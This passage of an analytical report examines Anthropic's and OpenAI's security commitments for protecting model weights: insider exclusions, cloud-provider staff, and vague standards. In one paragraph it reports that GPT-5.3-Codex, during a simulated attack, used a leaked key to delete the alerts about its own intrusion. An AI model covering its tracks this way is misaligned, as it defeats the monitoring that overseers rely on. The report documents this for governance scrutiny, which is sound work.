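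Two-party control also constrains the insiders whom the standard excludes. Anthropic applies it to "any employee needing access to model weights", and anyone who can obtain that access is by definition a sophisticated insider. A disgruntled researcher must first get a colleague's approval or recruit one as an accomplice. Anthropic was therefore doing more to guard against these insiders than it promised.

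That is a point in its favour, but it does not replace the commitment. People whose jobs involve the weights have good reasons to ask for access, and their colleagues will usually approve. Once a dishonest researcher has access, only whatever monitoring and limits on outgoing data Anthropic has in place can prevent a theft. Anthropic had at least arguably promised in version 2.1 that these controls would stop most such thefts, but under version 2.2 it could meet the standard even if they did not.

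### A test that staff could run for themselves

Greenblatt's third argument concerned employees' ability to criticise Anthropic's security. One of the easiest ways for a security-minded employee to judge the company's defences is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves. Under the old footnote, an engineer who concluded that they easily could had grounds to think that Anthropic was falling short. Under the new one, that conclusion has no bearing on whether the company meets its standard if the engineer has access to the relevant systems.

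Employees without access can still ask the question, but they know less about the systems and so are less able to answer it. Greenblatt added that staff would find it harder to explain their complaints to colleagues. Almost anyone at a technology company can understand "I could take the weights home tonight", but a complaint that organised criminals could probably get in requires an argument about what organised criminals can do.

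An employee's own estimate is not conclusive, since the employee may not know about every alarm. But outsiders cannot see the systems at all, and Anthropic's policy promises staff a process for reporting possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection from retaliation. That process works only if employees can recognise a violation, and the new footnote removed the simplest way for the most knowledgeable employees to do so.

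### Was Anthropic breaking its policy before 14 May?

The timing led Greenblatt to a more serious suspicion, that Anthropic had been out of compliance until it changed the rule. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The policy requires ASL-3 security, or equivalent interim measures, for a model that Anthropic cannot show to be far enough below the threshold.
2. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4.
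3. It probably knew so before 14 May, because it released the model on 22 May.
4. On 14 May it lowered the requirement.
5. A company that already met the higher requirement would have had little reason to lower it.

If all five are right, then for some days or weeks Anthropic protected a model less well than its own policy required.

Anthropic's documents establish steps 1, 2 and 4. The other two are guesses, and Greenblatt listed several ways in which Anthropic might have complied throughout:

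- It had temporary measures that met the old requirement but were too costly to keep up.
- It deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new text took effect.
- A late security assessment, perhaps one that the standard did not require, found a weakness, and Anthropic relied on temporary measures until it changed the policy. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on such a last-minute check.
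- It reached its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May. Greenblatt called this technically possible but hoped it was wrong, since it would leave eight days between the decision and the release. To delay the tests until the requirement had dropped would be "especially bad".

The first two deserve to be taken seriously because the policy allows interim security measures and Anthropic would not have had to announce them publicly.

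Anthropic may also have an innocent explanation that Greenblatt did not list. The old footnote was ambiguous, and under the policy Anthropic is to clear up unintentional ambiguities in its next update. If the company's leaders had always taken "most insider risk" to exclude people with authorised access, version 2.2 only made their reading explicit. The changelog allows for this, since it says the company had previously excluded only one group "explicitly". But Anthropic did not call the revision a clarification, a word it had used freely for earlier changes to the policy. It wrote that the update "excludes" two groups and then argued that neither warranted protection.

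The best later evidence comes from Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of why Anthropic rewrote the policy. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and so was there when the footnote changed. According to Karnofsky, people were confused about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some believed it should prevent even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thought "would have been an unrealistic goal" for the time Anthropic had. Others believed it didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data.

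Version 2.2 contains the lower reading, which Karnofsky called achievable but not very ambitious. He called the higher reading ambitious but not reasonably achievable.

This makes step 5 of Greenblatt's inference much more plausible. If the old footnote had the stricter meaning, Anthropic very likely could not have met it in May 2025. But the account comes from one employee, who gave it nine months later and was describing what people had believed rather than explaining the footnote. It also suggests that people inside the company had not agreed on a single standard that Anthropic could have breached.

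| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic removed staff with access from the standard eight days before activating it | Established by the two versions of the policy |
| The excluded group is a large share of technical staff | Plausible, but Anthropic gave no number |
| Anthropic could not have met the strictest reading of the old standard in time | Karnofsky's opinion, with inside knowledge |
| Anthropic changed the footnote because it could not meet the old one | A reasonable inference, though Anthropic gave another reason |
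| Anthropic broke its policy before 14 May | Conjecture |

The most likely explanation is that, with Opus 4 nearly ready, Anthropic realised its commitment could be read as a promise it could not keep, and replaced it with one it could. If so, it narrowed the commitment in order to meet it, whether or not the company was ever in breach. Anthropic may also have sincerely believed that the stricter promise was not worth keeping.

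Greenblatt did not think a short lapse would have done much harm, partly because the weapons threshold already includes some caution. Greenblatt guessed that AI models of that time, without safeguards, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which is terrible but far from a threat to human survival. The main complaint was the lack of visibility. Greenblatt wanted to know how many employees the new wording excluded, what had triggered the change and why Anthropic believed it had remained in compliance. The policy and activation report don't explain any of this, so outsiders had to trust the company, and would have to do the same when models were more dangerous.

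### The promise to define ASL-4

Garrison Lovely's report for Obsolete concerned another commitment. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was meant to keep the company from handling one level of danger before it had worked out how to recognise and deal with the next. Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but Lovely found no public definition of ASL-4 in its current policy.

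An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision, which changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model is approaching the next level, and that these were missing.

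Each side has a point. Anthropic defines a threshold called CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and expects it to require ASL-4 protections. But the policy contains little about those protections beyond the aim of stopping state-level thieves and a plan to add information later.

The changelog also gives a more precise date than the spokesperson did. In the entry for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic recorded that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. So Anthropic was not breaking the policy in force when it released Opus 4, because it had withdrawn the promise less than eight weeks earlier.

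Lovely's complaint that few people would have noticed the change is justified. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's version history page mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. A marked-up copy linked from the page does discuss the change, but even Lovely missed this at first and corrected the article after publication to acknowledge it.

Lovely also asked what a commitment means if the company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely then noted that TIME had reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November of that year, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.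 Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article appeared.

The Obsolete article did not cover the insider footnote. Greenblatt raised it in the comments beneath a copy of the article, and Lovely agreed that it was "a more significant walkback". That seems right, because the footnote concerned who might steal a model Anthropic had just released, while the ASL-4 promise was about preparing for later models.

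Both changes relaxed an obligation that would have applied when Anthropic activated ASL-3, and Anthropic made both within the eight weeks before activation. This makes convenience a more plausible explanation of the footnote than it would be if there had been only one change. But the March revision also added commitments, including the CBRN-4 threshold, so Anthropic was not simply removing commitments before the launch.

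### Credit, and the comparison with rivals

Greenblatt thanked Anthropic for listing and explaining its policy changes on a public page, and thought that other companies had made worse security commitments. Outsiders can't catch a company narrowing its insider-threat commitment if it never specified which insiders it would stop. As far as Greenblatt could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be dangerous enough to need ASL-3, and their developers had much weaker protections.

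Public criticism is therefore a poor guide to which company is least secure. It is also scarce. Greenblatt had left other concerns about AI companies unpublished because, he said, this kind of work is time-consuming and costly.

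## Does the ASL-3 commitment cover the staff of cloud providers?

Customers can use Claude through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To run the model, a cloud service needs the weights on its servers, in buildings that Anthropic does not own or staff. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to stop corporate spies, but since May 2025 that promise has not covered insiders with access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic did not specify whether an Amazon engineer or a Google executive counts as such an insider.

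Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the ASL-3 commitment does cover cloud providers' staff and that Anthropic was probably breaking it. He had sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two earlier, and Stein-Perlman had raised the point publicly before that. Habryka published his argument in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude.

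### The argument

Habryka's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The ASL-3 standard covers "corporate espionage teams", including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Partly documented.* Anthropic lists such teams as in scope. That this includes teams at its own hosts is an inference from the lack of any exemption for them.
2. Claude's weights sit in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. *Largely documented since.* Habryka inferred it from the many regions in which the clouds offered Claude. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company confirmed that all three clouds serve models that require ASL-3 protection. That the data centres have no special defences is still an inference.
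3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order physical access to the machines. *Inferred.* Habryka doubted that Anthropic has cameras on the machines or access logs that the host could not alter. Even if it does, he thought, it would struggle to confirm that the host was telling the truth about where the machines are and how they are connected.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty. *Inferred.* Habryka relied on general knowledge of computer security and on a paper in which Anthropic described how to protect a model from the people who run the hardware. Most of the measures in it, he wrote, are not yet standard practice in data centres.
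5. Anthropic is therefore not "highly protected" against a group it promised to stop, and is probably in breach.

Habryka considered whether Anthropic could exempt the big cloud companies by counting them among the most capable non-state groups, about ten of which the standard excludes. He objected that a cloud host would not need the kind of novel attack that those groups can build. This objection does not quite apply, because the exclusion depends on what a group can do, not on the method it chooses. His other objection is stronger, because if Amazon and Google qualify, so do many other organisations, and the total can't be near ten. Neither of the Anthropic employees who answered him relied on this exclusion.

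The argument depends most on the third and fourth premises, which concern private arrangements between Anthropic and its hosts. In an earlier exchange, a commenter conceded that customers often have to trust their cloud company to some extent, but said that many technical and non-technical controls exist to reduce the risk, and that some of these companies also run classified computing for the American government. The commenter asked Habryka why one should assume those controls are too weak. Habryka answered that the classified facilities are separate from the ordinary ones, and offered a bet at two to one that an independent expert would not find Anthropic robust to a senior insider at a host.

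Anthropic has since given the distinction some support. It runs a version of Claude for national security customers in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, but lists its main commercial models under the providers' general platforms. Anthropic could still have negotiated extra protection for its machines on those platforms. Habryka acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely.

The conclusion also depends on how strictly one reads "highly protected against most attackers' attempts". Anthropic did not promise to stop every attacker in scope, so one could argue that a weakness only three companies in the world can exploit is compatible with those words. But these companies already have the machines, which makes them unusually well placed to steal the weights, and they have more use for the weights than most companies do. A promise to stop corporate spies loses much of its value if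 it excludes them.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first, from an account opened for the purpose. Clinton wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all environments where it deploys its models, that "cloud environments are no different", and that the company had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. Clinton agreed that an exception would have been a violation, but could not discuss specific partners.

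Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's backing. He accepted that Anthropic was meeting its commitment on this point if that was the case, but he was sceptical because he had only Clinton's word for it.

Karnofsky then wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope, that the 14 May change to the policy made this clear, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executive approval, or that executives would agree to such a theft until AI was far more capable.

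Clinton's second answer was very brief and is public only in Habryka's summary. Clinton told him that the 14 May change addressed his concerns, and added some remarks off the record.

These answers are consistent if Clinton's first answer meant that Anthropic applies the same standard on cloud providers' systems as elsewhere, with the same people excluded. But someone who read only that first answer could easily have concluded that Anthropic could withstand a hostile cloud provider. Clinton never publicly claimed that. Habryka's best guess was that Anthropic counted cloud providers' employees as "insiders" and their executives as "sophisticated insiders", and so had no commitment to stop the executives. He called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider", though "not wholly inconsistent".

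### What the policy means by "insider"

Anthropic defined "basic insider risk" and "sophisticated insider risk" by the access an insider has, but it did not define "insider". The 14 May exclusion could cover many of Amazon's staff if an insider is anyone with access, but it covers none of them if an insider must work for Anthropic.

The wording of version 2.2 favours the narrower meaning. Anthropic attached the definitions as a footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, so they seem to explain which employees it meant. When it justified the exclusion in the changelog, it referred to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Its description of the lower ASL-2 tier also covers suppliers and workforce under separate headings, with the insider risk programme under workforce.

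The standard's criterion on third-party environments extends the standard to the cloud but does not specify whom the standard excludes there. Anthropic must document how its models meet the other security criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so it cannot treat security inside a Google data centre as Google's responsibility alone. But the criterion would still have a purpose if Google's staff were insiders, because Anthropic would have to show that criminals and other outsiders could not get in through Google. The criterion also requires only documentation, which Anthropic has no duty to publish in full.

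To support the broader meaning, Karnofsky cited a web page by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government body that advises on such threats. He had searched for "insider risk", opened the first result that looked authoritative, and thought it supported something closer to his reading. The page is relevant evidence of how security professionals use the word "insider", but weaker evidence of what Anthropic meant, because the company's own changelog refers to employees.

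RAND's report on securing model weights, which the policy cites as guidance, gives some support to both answers. A commenter found a passage that gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies that there are other kinds. But the commenter noted that almost everywhere else, the report mentions only employees when it discusses insiders.

Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and said none outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. When he gave Claude and Google's Gemini the policy, their answers also supported his reading. This is modest evidence, since he chose the people and wrote the questions. Habryka gave a 75% chance that a neutral third party would agree with him and offered to bet on it. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, though he was not confident about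 this.

Habryka also argued that the broader meaning leads to absurd results. If the head of a rival technology company can be an insider, Anthropic could send that person the unencrypted weights, ask for a promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy. Karnofsky later answered part of this by pointing out that Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the attacker was out of scope for ASL-3. That is true, but ASL-3 would still not commit Anthropic to preventing the theft.

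The broader meaning also fits poorly with Karnofsky's case for a lower standard, which relied on the company keeping the trusted group small and vetted. Anthropic can do that with its own researchers, but it does not hire Amazon's technicians and cannot dismiss a Google executive. It has to rely on its hosts to vet their own staff, and Google develops models that compete with Claude. The hosts have a strong interest in honest staff, because customers would leave a cloud whose employees stole from them, but that interest offers little protection if a host's own leaders order the theft.

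Habryka has the better case on the text alone. But the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on unintended ambiguities. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky held either post or cited a ruling from someone who did.

### Authorised access, and a change of position

The discussion continued after Anthropic excluded its cloud providers' staff. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people were excluded, at least twenty times the 50 to 100 that readers had assumed, and he thought the difference was too large to leave to interpretation.

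Karnofsky doubted that thousands of the partners' staff had authorised access to the weights. Habryka objected that authorisation did not matter, because the policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights, and a data centre executive can more or less walk up to those. He added that someone stealing the weights would not wait for authorisation.

Karnofsky admitted that he had meant to exclude only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. This makes the excluded group much smaller, but it also undoes most of his original defence. An Amazon manager who can reach the servers but isn't authorised to use the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so the standard covers theft by that manager. Habryka said this made his original argument "very relevant again".

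Karnofsky wrote that he thought the attackers in scope included partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He had earlier guessed that it would be quite difficult for such people to take the weights, though he was not confident of it.

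The table applies the three readings to some invented cases.

| Who at the cloud provider tries to steal the weights | "Insider" means Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | "Insider" includes anyone with access to the systems (Habryka's first guess at Anthropic's view) | Only people with authorised access to the weights are excluded (Karnofsky's later view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An espionage team with no authorised access, on an executive's orders | In scope | Out of scope if the team or the executive has access to the systems | In scope |
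| An executive with authorised access | In scope if using an espionage team | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A technician who services the servers, bribed by a criminal gang | In scope, because the gang is | Out of scope | In scope |
| The same technician, acting alone | Unclear | Out of scope | In scope |

Habryka's reading also has trouble with a cloud technician who acts alone. Such a person is not an espionage team, a criminal group or an internal employee of Anthropic, and so does not clearly belong to any group on the policy's list. Karnofsky's later view handles this case better and is arguably the most sensible of the three as a security policy, but it is hard to find in the words Anthropic published.

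It also makes the dispute depend on two facts that Anthropic has not disclosed: who at its hosts has authorised access, and whether everyone else there could get the weights anyway. Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone at Amazon, Google or Microsoft might be authorised. He wondered whether the group included people such as Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, or Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. By the end he thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, still had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised.

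### Would a cloud company try?

Habryka gave about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such an operation, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would decide within the next year that an attempt on a competitor's weights was worth the risk. The 6% covers an attempt on any competitor, so the chance of a successful theft from Anthropic would be lower.

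He said the likely scandal would be very serious but not unprecedented, comparing it to the one Volkswagen faced for cheating on emissions tests. Many people shared Karnofsky's doubts about motive. On Twitter, one critic told Habryka that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that Microsoft would suffer permanent damage.

Habryka replied with some hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then

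0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3% of the company's value.

If getting caught would destroy a fraction *L* of Microsoft's value, the expected loss is 0.10 × *L*, so on these figures the theft pays only if *L* is below 30%. This calculation leaves out the executives' own fear of prison. Habryka agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet in November 2025 and argued only that it might become a better one within months. His estimate of the chance of getting caught is probably too low, since many people would have to take part and keep quiet, and using the stolen model could reveal that the company had it.

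The deeper disagreement was over whether a thief's motive matters. Karnofsky clearly thought it did. He was worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought that keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough security for the models of that time. He thought a theft by Microsoft would add no appreciable risk of that kind, though it could at higher levels of capability. His point about danger is sound, because a cloud company that stole Claude to improve its own products would have good reason to guard the copy and no reason to give it to a terrorist.

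But Anthropic's standard promised protection against certain kinds of attacker, whether or not they had a strong motive or were likely to spread the weights. Habryka thought it odd to promise robustness against corporate spies and then leave out those at three of the world's largest companies, which have more reason than most to want a leading model. On Twitter, he asked what Toyota, by contrast, would do with the weights.

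Habryka did not think the hosting arrangement was especially reckless. He was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world, and had long thought its security commitments were unrealistically aggressive. He found Karnofsky's account of the danger reasonable, and was fine with Anthropic not defending against major American competitors, as long as the policy made this clear. He cared about "the RSP meaning anything at all". If the policy did not predict what Anthropic would do, he wanted people to know, so that they could push for governance that does not rely on companies keeping to such documents.

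In a postscript, Habryka raised a different worry, which would be more serious if correct. He believed Microsoft's data centres were considerably less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's capabilities could now get at Claude's weights there. The commitment covers criminal gangs wherever the weights are held, however "insider" is defined, and a gang might well sell what it stole. But Habryka's only evidence was Microsoft's general reputation, and he said he was "really not confident".

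### Did Anthropic clarify the wording?

Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference. Anthropic could exempt the major cloud providers by name, use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording and concluded more generally that the policy contained more specific detail than was wise.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed the list of attackers and the criterion on third-party environments, the clauses that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over. The new version does not define "insider" or mention the staff of cloud providers, and it uses "insider" more loosely than before. One passage refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", and another counts AI systems as insiders alongside humans.

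In April 2026 Anthropic revised two passages that readers had found unclear, but they concerned the threshold for automated AI research and the company's freedom to pause development. Anthropic also did not mention insiders or cloud staff in its notes on the next two revisions, in April and May.

In the risk report it published with the February rewrite, Anthropic again placed corporate espionage in scope for ASL-3 and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It still defined such insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and did not adopt Karnofsky's narrower understanding of the term. None of the ten "notable" security controls described in the report deals specifically with a host's staff handling the machines. One does restrict remote access, by allowing only approved devices that Anthropic manages to log in to systems containing weights.

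Anthropic also gave a new reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it had argued that the danger did not warrant protection against them. It now wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If a cloud provider's executives are sophisticated insiders, Anthropic has conceded that it cannot yet reliably stop them. If they are not, its commitment to stop corporate spies still applies to them, and the only public evidence that it can do so is Clinton's assurance and Karnofsky's impression.

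## What did OpenAI claim about security for its High-capability models?

Habryka and Karnofsky could argue about cloud providers' staff because Anthropic had published a list of the attackers it meant to stop. OpenAI's safety policy has no such list, so OpenAI's critics first had to work out what its security standard required and whether the company had claimed to meet it.

### The High standard

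OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, sets the rules for High-capability models. In the original version, from December 2023, OpenAI had promised to tailor its security to dangerous models "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning theft of the weights. The security section of the 2025 version does not mention weights.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model that reaches High in any of them needs security controls, which are the only safeguards OpenAI requires at that level for self-improvement. OpenAI must secure the model while developing it, but can leave misuse safeguards until it offers the model to the public.

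The six practices that OpenAI requires break down into sixteen items. An employee could check some of them fairly easily:

- Staff must log in with multi-factor authentication and from managed devices.
- Security staff must be on call around the clock.
- Outside auditors must regularly test the controls.
- More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.

Other items are closer to attitudes than to specific measures. OpenAI says it will "embrace Zero Trust principles", meaning that its systems should check every request, even one from inside the network. Access to a High model "may require additional approvals", which leaves open whether one employee can reach the weights alone.

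OpenAI listed sixteen security measures but described the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to an intelligence service. A company that followed all sixteen could still say it had met OpenAI's standard even if a criminal gang stole its model weights. Anthropic did roughly the reverse, naming its attackers and dropping most of its list of measures.

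*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on Stein-Perlman's blog that April, approved of the general direction but said it was "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". It also said the standard lacked ambition and accountability. Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more broadly to OpenAI's assumption that ordinary layers of protection would be enough for High-level threats.

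Part of the standard covers what OpenAI was already doing. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had strict access controls, internal and external penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The April list includes all of these. Stein-Perlman later noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI had not defined any standard beyond its current security. That security might have been good enough, but a company that writes its existing practice into a standard does not have to improve much when a model triggers it.

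Like Anthropic, OpenAI assesses its own safeguards. A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

### The ChatGPT Agent system card

OpenAI applied the High standard for biology and chemistry when it released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. In the safety report accompanying the model, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it was taking a precautionary approach and "activating the associated safeguards".

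In the roughly 130-word section on security controls, OpenAI said it protects its weights with access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls (limits on outgoing data) and monitoring, and has "purpose-built" ways to detect and prevent their theft. It listed internal teams for detecting intrusions, studying attackers and managing insider risk, and said its spending on security grows with the power of its models. It gave no figures, named no attackers and did not mention the High standard.

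OpenAI's one other security claim in the card was that it had additional controls to reduce the risk of someone stealing a "helpful-only" version of the model. Developers train such versions not to refuse requests, so that testers can measure what a model can do. Protecting this version is a sensible priority because a thief would not have to remove any refusals.

OpenAI's claim that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk has little to do with security. The framework uses this phrase as the test for deployment safeguards, while security controls have to meet the separate High standard. In the card, OpenAI based the claim on three points about jailbreaks: they would be hard to find, it might ban people who tried them, and it expected to discover and fix any that became public. The remaining risks it discussed included dangerous text appearing briefly on screen while the agent works, but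 not theft of the weights. The closest it came to discussing theft was to consider whether customers with access to a less restricted version would have good security of their own.

OpenAI explained this emphasis by saying it expected people to try to cause harm mainly by asking the model repeatedly until something got through. This is plausible for a lone novice, who could hardly break into OpenAI. But the explanation does not address a more capable thief who sells or publishes the weights, a scenario Stein-Perlman accused the companies of avoiding.

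OpenAI published no test results for its security, although the card includes results for its other defences that readers can dispute. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous biological information out of the agent. Of the 179 submissions that they and the company's reviewers considered, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute also found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions, and OpenAI said it had fixed them all.

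### Stein-Perlman's assessment

Stein-Perlman reviewed the card about a week after the release and called its one paragraph on security vacuous. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its High standard, but it had not said so. The phrase "associated safeguards" might or might not include security, although under the framework it certainly should. Stein-Perlman would have welcomed an explicit statement but thought it would be hard to use, because the standard was so vague that a claim to meet it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

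"Vacuous" is slightly harsh, because egress controls and an insider-risk programme are real measures, and the April framework does not mention either by name. But OpenAI did not say how tightly it limited outgoing data.

OpenAI's staff could tell whether colleagues logged in without multi-factor authentication, and the framework gave them a way to report violations. In that respect they had more to go on than Anthropic's staff, who lost many of the yes-or-no questions they could check when the company dropped its list of measures. By contrast, outsiders had neither a checklist they could inspect nor a named attacker whose success would count against OpenAI.

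After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Stein-Perlman still found nothing substantive about security and guessed that it was "slightly above SL2" on RAND's scale. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, and the post gives no evidence for it. OpenAI has a programme for insider threats, which SL2 does not cover, and that is some reason to rate it above SL2. But nothing OpenAI had published showed that it could withstand the criminal syndicates and industrial spies covered by SL3.

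In the July review, Stein-Perlman rated OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Agent as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and better than every other AI company's, but considered Anthropic better in other ways.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

For the next few models, OpenAI mostly referred readers to what it had already written. In November 2025, it said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, had the same biology safeguards as GPT-5. A month later, its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

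OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again because it could not rule that level out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor.

A High-capability model makes weight security more important, since a thief would gain a capable hacking tool. It could also weaken that security if it attacked its developer's own systems. In one simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts about its own intrusion. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake and fixed the fault. The incident is still relevant to weight security because monitoring is one of the four defences OpenAI relies on to protect its weights.

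OpenAI also explained more clearly how it had reached its decision on the cyber safeguards. It published a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group had drawn on the full report in finding the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI withheld details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that might help attackers. The framework allows redactions for this reason or to protect intellectual property.

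The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold details such as the exact limit on outgoing data, which machines hold the weights and which alarms monitor them. It is a weaker reason for not saying which kinds of attackers the defences are meant to stop. Anthropic published such a list, and Google DeepMind tied its tiers to RAND's. Stronger attackers might learn from a list that OpenAI does not expect to keep them out, but most would already assume so.

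### The Midas Project's complaint

Five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by The Midas Project, an AI watchdog. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity but did not appear to have put misalignment safeguards in place before deploying it, and that this broke a California law. Such safeguards are meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The complaint does not concern weight theft.

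The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. For large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no further condition. But in the next column, which describes the risk, OpenAI warns that a model might get around the company's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without a person directing them.

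OpenAI answered that The Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project reads the text more accurately, because the condition is in the description of the risk, not in the requirement. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot act for long on its own is less likely to escape control. But the framework already lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI would then have to support that claim with tests of autonomy, and Stein-Perlman complained in July 2025 that it did not seem to be running any.

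The system card's evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that kind of autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, the model solved none of them.

OpenAI could have fixed the ambiguity earlier. Ten months before, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, qualified with "probably". The outcome makes no difference to weight security, because the same row requires High security controls and nobody suggested that these depend on autonomy. The episode does show how OpenAI handles unclear commitments. It left its text alone and published its interpretation with the model, whereas Anthropic rewrote its insider footnote eight days before it had to comply.

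### More detail in May 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the company's fullest public list of measures for protecting weights. OpenAI (2026) released the framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares the new list with the two accounts from 2025.

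| Subject | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Security section of the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, July 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Data encryption as one layer of defence | – | Weights encrypted in storage and in transit |
| Access | Strictly limited; "may require additional approvals" | "Access control" | Approval by several people, with detailed logs |
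| Outgoing data | Network controls | "Egress controls" | Restricted by default where models run |
| Insiders | Included in threat models | Insider-risk programme | Screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity |
| Outside checks | Regular third-party audits | – | ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 Type II audits |
| Outside attackers named | None | None | None |

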